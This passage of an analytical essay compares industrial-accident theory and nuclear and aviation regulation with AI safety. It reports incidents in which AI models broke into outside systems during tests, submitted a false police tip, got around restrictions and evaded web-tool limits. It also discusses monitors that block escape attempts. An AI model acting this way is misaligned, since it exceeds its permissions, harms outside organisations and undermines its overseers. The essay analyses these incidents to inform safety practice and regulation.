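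In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began studying organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than this theory implied. They found that crews on American aircraft carriers followed a strict hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency let whoever knew most about the problem make the decisions. If that is right, an organisation can be both centralised and flexible. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), these "high-reliability organisations" also treat small irregularities as warnings, value maintenance, have people check one another's work, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to punish someone.

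The two theories are hard to test against each other because admirers of reliable organisations can say that any organisation that has an accident was never truly reliable, while Perrow's followers can say that one without an accident simply hasn't had it yet. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tried to get around this by studying near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and concluded that they fitted Perrow's theory better. In 1968, a bomber crashed near the radar station in Greenland that it was monitoring from the air. The Air Force had sent it there as a safeguard against false alarms, but a crash on the station itself could have looked like an attack.

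Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will increase as companies connect AI agents to more tools and let them act without waiting for approval. These accidents should result from combinations of individually reasonable choices, sometimes including safety measures, and even careful companies should be unable to avoid them for long. The reliability view predicts that accident rates will differ widely between companies with similar systems. A company that investigates minor failures and lets safety staff stop work should have fewer serious incidents and rarely see the same fault recur.

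An outside body could check these predictions by counting incidents per million agent tasks at several companies. It would first have to record each company's safety practices and how much its agents could do without approval. It would also have to look for incidents itself, because otherwise a company that searches hard and reports everything would look worse than one that does neither.

Some evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, whose *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without their normal cybersecurity safeguards. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that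 in one case a software package from the test was online for about an hour and reached 15 real systems, and Claude obtained a security company's credentials. In another, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise.

This is close to what Perrow would expect. Removing the safeguards and describing a simulation were reasonable as long as the connection was closed. The danger arose during a safety test, as it did at Chernobyl. But the coupling was looser than in a reactor, since one model had time to detect the mistake and stop.

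The record on reliability is mixed. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after it had published the other three. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had done. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other incident as serious. The response was thorough, but Claude's review was less independent than a human's or a different model's would be, because Claude may overlook the same things as the Claude models it was checking.

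Anthropic also paused some training and moved teams to security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The teams had to meet set conditions before returning to their old jobs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. High-reliability organisations take similar measures. Their success at Anthropic will depend on whether similar faults recur, which the company's own reports cannot fully settle.

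### Six lessons from older industries

AI safety researchers had drawn on the famous accidents some years earlier. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, treated organisational failure as one of four sources of catastrophe, along with malicious use, competition between developers, and AI that escapes control. It used Challenger and Chernobyl to argue that experts with good intentions can still cause disasters, and urged AI companies to build a safety culture.

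Kroll and colleagues draw on some of the same accidents but reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself. They think it distracts from how harm arises in real systems made up of software, people and incentives. Their title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book that blamed carmakers as well as drivers for crashes. AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into two groups, and stands for the test results that companies mistake for safety. The paper lists six "unlearned lessons":

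| Lesson | Accidents cited | Sign of it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Companies treat benchmark scores as safety |
| Incentives favour growth and schedules | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Constant haste uses up safety margins | Chernobyl, the submarine USS Scorpion | Companies talk of an "AI race" and ship unfinished products |
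| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Findings about harm go through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe parts can make an unsafe system | Chernobyl, cybersecurity failures | Filters take the place of control over the whole system |
| Blame falls on operators and users | Uber's self-driving car, Air France 447, Chernobyl | A "human in the loop" takes the liability |

The Boeing case is the most useful of these for reasoning from past experience. Boeing told regulators that a new flight-control system on the 737 MAX had worked well on a military tanker. But the tanker's version compared two sensors while the airliner's relied on one, and the airline pilots did not know how the versions differed. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The engineers who reused Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5 had made the same kind of mistake.

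Silicon Valley Bank is a good example of refusing bad news. A test by its risk staff showed that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank. The bank changed the assumptions in the model. Rates then rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years after the change.

Some of the other cases are weaker. Nobody has established why the Scorpion sank in 1968, so it is hard to blame a hurried overhaul. Chernobyl appears under three lessons, and the paper says investigators found no faulty component and no departure from procedure. INSAG-7 found both, since the control rods had a dangerous design and the crew had inserted too few of them. Chernobyl is therefore poor evidence that safe parts can make an unsafe system. Ariane 5 would have been a better example, because its computers shut down as their specification required.

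The paper's claim that the AI industry has not learned these lessons also rests on selected cases. One is a model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated how ill people were from how much their treatment had cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. In another case, an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. These failures are several years old and did not involve the companies now building the most advanced models. The signs in the table plausibly describe such companies, but the paper does not compare companies to find out how common each sign is, or whether companies that show a given sign cause more harm.

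Its best evidence that AI companies could do better comes from the software industry. Large internet companies keep their services running with a discipline called site reliability engineering. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept. If the target is 99.9% availability, the budget for a 30-day month is about 43 minutes of downtime. Once a service has used that up, its team holds back new features. Executives can usually override the rule, but they have to justify doing so afterwards. This gives engineers an agreed number to point to, which Thiokol's engineers did not have on the night before Challenger's launch.

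An AI company could set a similar budget for unauthorised actions by its agents. But an agent's mistake on somebody else's website may go unnoticed and cost the company nothing, whereas an outage is obvious within minutes and loses it money. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure to improve safety has to come from outside the company.

### What nuclear history can offer AI regulators

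Many proposals for outside pressure borrow from nuclear policy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and sorts them into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** Some study the years around the first atomic bomb. Toby Ord argues that Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project should warn AI developers against putting off safety work until the last moment, since secrecy would not give them a long lead.
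- **International security.** Others borrow ideas about deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other's most advanced systems.
- **International institutions.** Many discuss an equivalent of the IAEA. Inspectors can account for uranium far more easily than for software, so some authors would monitor advanced computer chips instead.
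- **Domestic safety rules.** The newest group looks at nuclear power, aviation and other regulated industries for ways to license AI, report incidents and assign liability.

Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, in reply to the common criticism that AI and nuclear technology are too different for such lessons to be useful. An analogy can give people concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a new situation precisely, and it can help them avoid policies that failed. It can also make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. For example, supporters of international control of AI point out that governments seriously debated international control of atomic energy in 1946.

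Hatz's argument is persuasive when the analogy is used for concepts or ambitious ideas, because neither use claims that the same outcome will follow. It is less persuasive for warnings, which require the two cases to be alike in the relevant respect, even if the technologies differ. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 partly because it seemed to preserve an American lead. That is a warning for AI negotiators only if today's rivals would also reject an agreement that left one of them ahead. Hatz also included only works that drew recommendations for AI from nuclear history, so the review shows how people use the analogy but not whether it leads to good policy.

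In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, an October 2023 article in *Time*, Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who has worked on nuclear plant safety, argued that if AI companies believe their products are as dangerous as nuclear weapons, they should accept the kind of regulation that nuclear plants face. Developers would have to show that a system was safe before using it, instead of releasing it and fixing problems later. One of the works that Hatz reviews recommends a similar approach, called "affirmative safety".

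The main objection to applying these lessons to AI is that it is general-purpose software. A nuclear regulator starts from one main hazard, the release of radioactive material, and works backwards through a limited number of barriers and the ways each can fail. A single AI model may write code, answer medical questions and fill in government forms. Engineers have no agreed list of the accidents it could cause, and no failure rates like those they use for pumps and valves. If a law required a hazard analysis now, companies might produce documents that had little to do with safety.

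Khlaaf gives a partial answer in her 2023 paper *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She borrows a practice from self-driving cars, where engineers define the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for and assess its safety only under those conditions. An AI model that reads chest X-rays could have similarly defined conditions of use. Nobody can show that a system is safe without saying what it is for, so its generality is a reason to limit its use. This works well for hospitals and power grids. It would make a general assistant much less useful, because people value being able to use it for things its makers never listed.

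After Fukushima, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare for a loss of power whatever the cause, so it did not need a complete list of causes. A regulator could likewise ask an AI company to demonstrate that it can detect a model acting outside its instructions, cut off its access quickly, and find out what it has done. Inspectors could test these abilities without agreeing on why models misbehave, though the tests would not measure how much harm a model could do before someone stopped it.

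### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, suggesting it might have information about a case. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates to 7 October.

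Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction to reach protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) that the city's police criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip. The notification actually came 81 days after the tip.

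Aviation and nuclear power have firm rules for reporting incidents. American nuclear plants must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about the most serious events within an hour and about many lesser ones within four or eight hours. A written report is due within 60 days of discovery. The rules list the types of event that operators must report, such as the failure of a safety system, and many of these events hurt nobody.

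American aviation also has a confidential reporting system, which grew out of a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood when they could descend, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days.

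The need that produced these rules exists in AI too. Fortune notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, and Axios mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model in one of its own tests. Several organisations ran into similar trouble within a few months, and each could have learned from the others. Sharing reports would help even though no AI model is built like a reactor, because it would alert others whose systems may have the same fault.

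A reporting deadline would probably have helped less in Philadelphia than it seems. Nuclear deadlines usually start when the operator discovers an event, and alarms and inspections at plants reveal many faults quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic found most of its cases in a review that began in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests and covered less serious cases later, so much of the delay may have come before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. A useful rule would have to require companies to look for incidents as well as report them promptly.

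AI companies should be good at looking for signs of trouble, because transcripts can record nearly everything a model does. Many airlines routinely check data recorded on ordinary flights for such signs, and an AI company could do the same with its transcripts. It can also search old transcripts again when it learns of a new kind of failure, as Anthropic did in August.

But a list of incidents is much more useful with a count of how many runs were checked. For the July incidents, Anthropic reported three in about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one in 47,000. Rijo points out that its October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts. Nobody outside the company can use that report to work out how often Claude does such things, or whether the company's changes reduce them. Anthropic did switch off live internet access in all its internal evaluations as a clear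 precaution, until it confirms that its new monitoring works reliably.

Openness is also riskier in AI than in nuclear power. A public report about a sticking valve helps other plants and seldom helps anyone attack them, but a detailed account of how a model broke into a server could help criminals as well as developers. Anthropic left out names and some details to avoid exposing flaws in other people's systems, partly because those people asked it to. This is a reason to share the details confidentially with a regulator and other developers, and to publish the number of incidents.

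### After a "Chernobyl-scale disaster"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has said in interviews that the head of a leading AI company told him governments would regulate AI only after a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". Russell did not name the executive, so nobody can check the remark. The remark is a prediction about politics, so the evidence for it has to come from what governments do after accidents.

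Chernobyl changed international rules quickly, but only in a limited way. The Soviet Union had not publicly announced the accident when radiation alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant revealed it on 28 April 1986. That September, governments adopted two conventions at the IAEA. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radioactive material across borders, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and give help. In 1989 plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect one another's plants and share reports of faults. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires countries to report on the safety of their plants and review one another's reports, but it contains no penalties.

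Chernobyl hardly changed American nuclear rules at first. Three Mile Island had changed them far more, although it killed nobody, because it happened in a type of reactor that many American utilities owned. A disaster's size seems to matter less than whether officials think something similar could happen in their own industry. If a Chinese AI model caused a catastrophe, American companies might say that their models were different, and Chinese companies would be just as likely to say this if the model were American.

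The notification convention also depended on neighbouring countries being able to detect radiation. Fortune reported that none of the organisations Claude broke into had noticed before Anthropic told them. A government that signed a similar agreement on AI might have no way of knowing when another government had failed to report an incident.

Chernobyl may be the wrong precedent for new regulation, since governments already licensed reactors in 1986. American medicines before 1938 are a closer match for AI, because companies could sell them without first showing that they were safe. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. A reform bill had been before Congress since 1933, which supports Birkland's view that disasters change policy when advocates are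 already organised. On this evidence the executive may be right that a disaster would bring regulation, but that disaster could be far smaller than Chernobyl.

Governments can also act without a catastrophe. In June 2026, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Amazon's chief executive warned the US Treasury secretary that people might be able to get around the safeguards on Anthropic's strongest models. American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* reports that the Commerce Department then told Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, and that the company shut the models down for everyone. But the order applied to only one company and set no general standard for other developers. It also came amid complaints about Anthropic's attitude, and both sides wanted the models back soon.

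In early 2026, Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, warned that commercial pressure to release AI before companies understand its flaws could lead to a disaster like the Hindenburg's, perhaps through a faulty update to self-driving cars or an attack that grounded airlines. The German airship caught fire while landing in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 36 people, and Wooldridge argues that the public then lost interest in airships. He predicts that an AI disaster would likewise ruin confidence in AI, however governments responded.

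Airships had problems besides the Hindenburg fire. The Hindenburg was filled with flammable hydrogen because the United States controlled nearly all the world's helium and would not export it. Its makers built another airship to use helium, but the American government refused to sell them any after Germany annexed Austria in 1938. The fire badly damaged public confidence in airships, but there were few of them to begin with, and by 1939 aeroplanes were carrying passengers across the Atlantic faster than an airship could.

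AI is already part of many products and has no obvious replacement, so a single disaster would be less likely to end it. People might still abandon one use of it, such as self-driving cars, where they can go back to driving themselves. Nuclear power after the 1986 Chernobyl accident is a better guide than airships to how much the reaction could differ between countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990. France, which already got most of its electricity from nuclear plants, kept building them.
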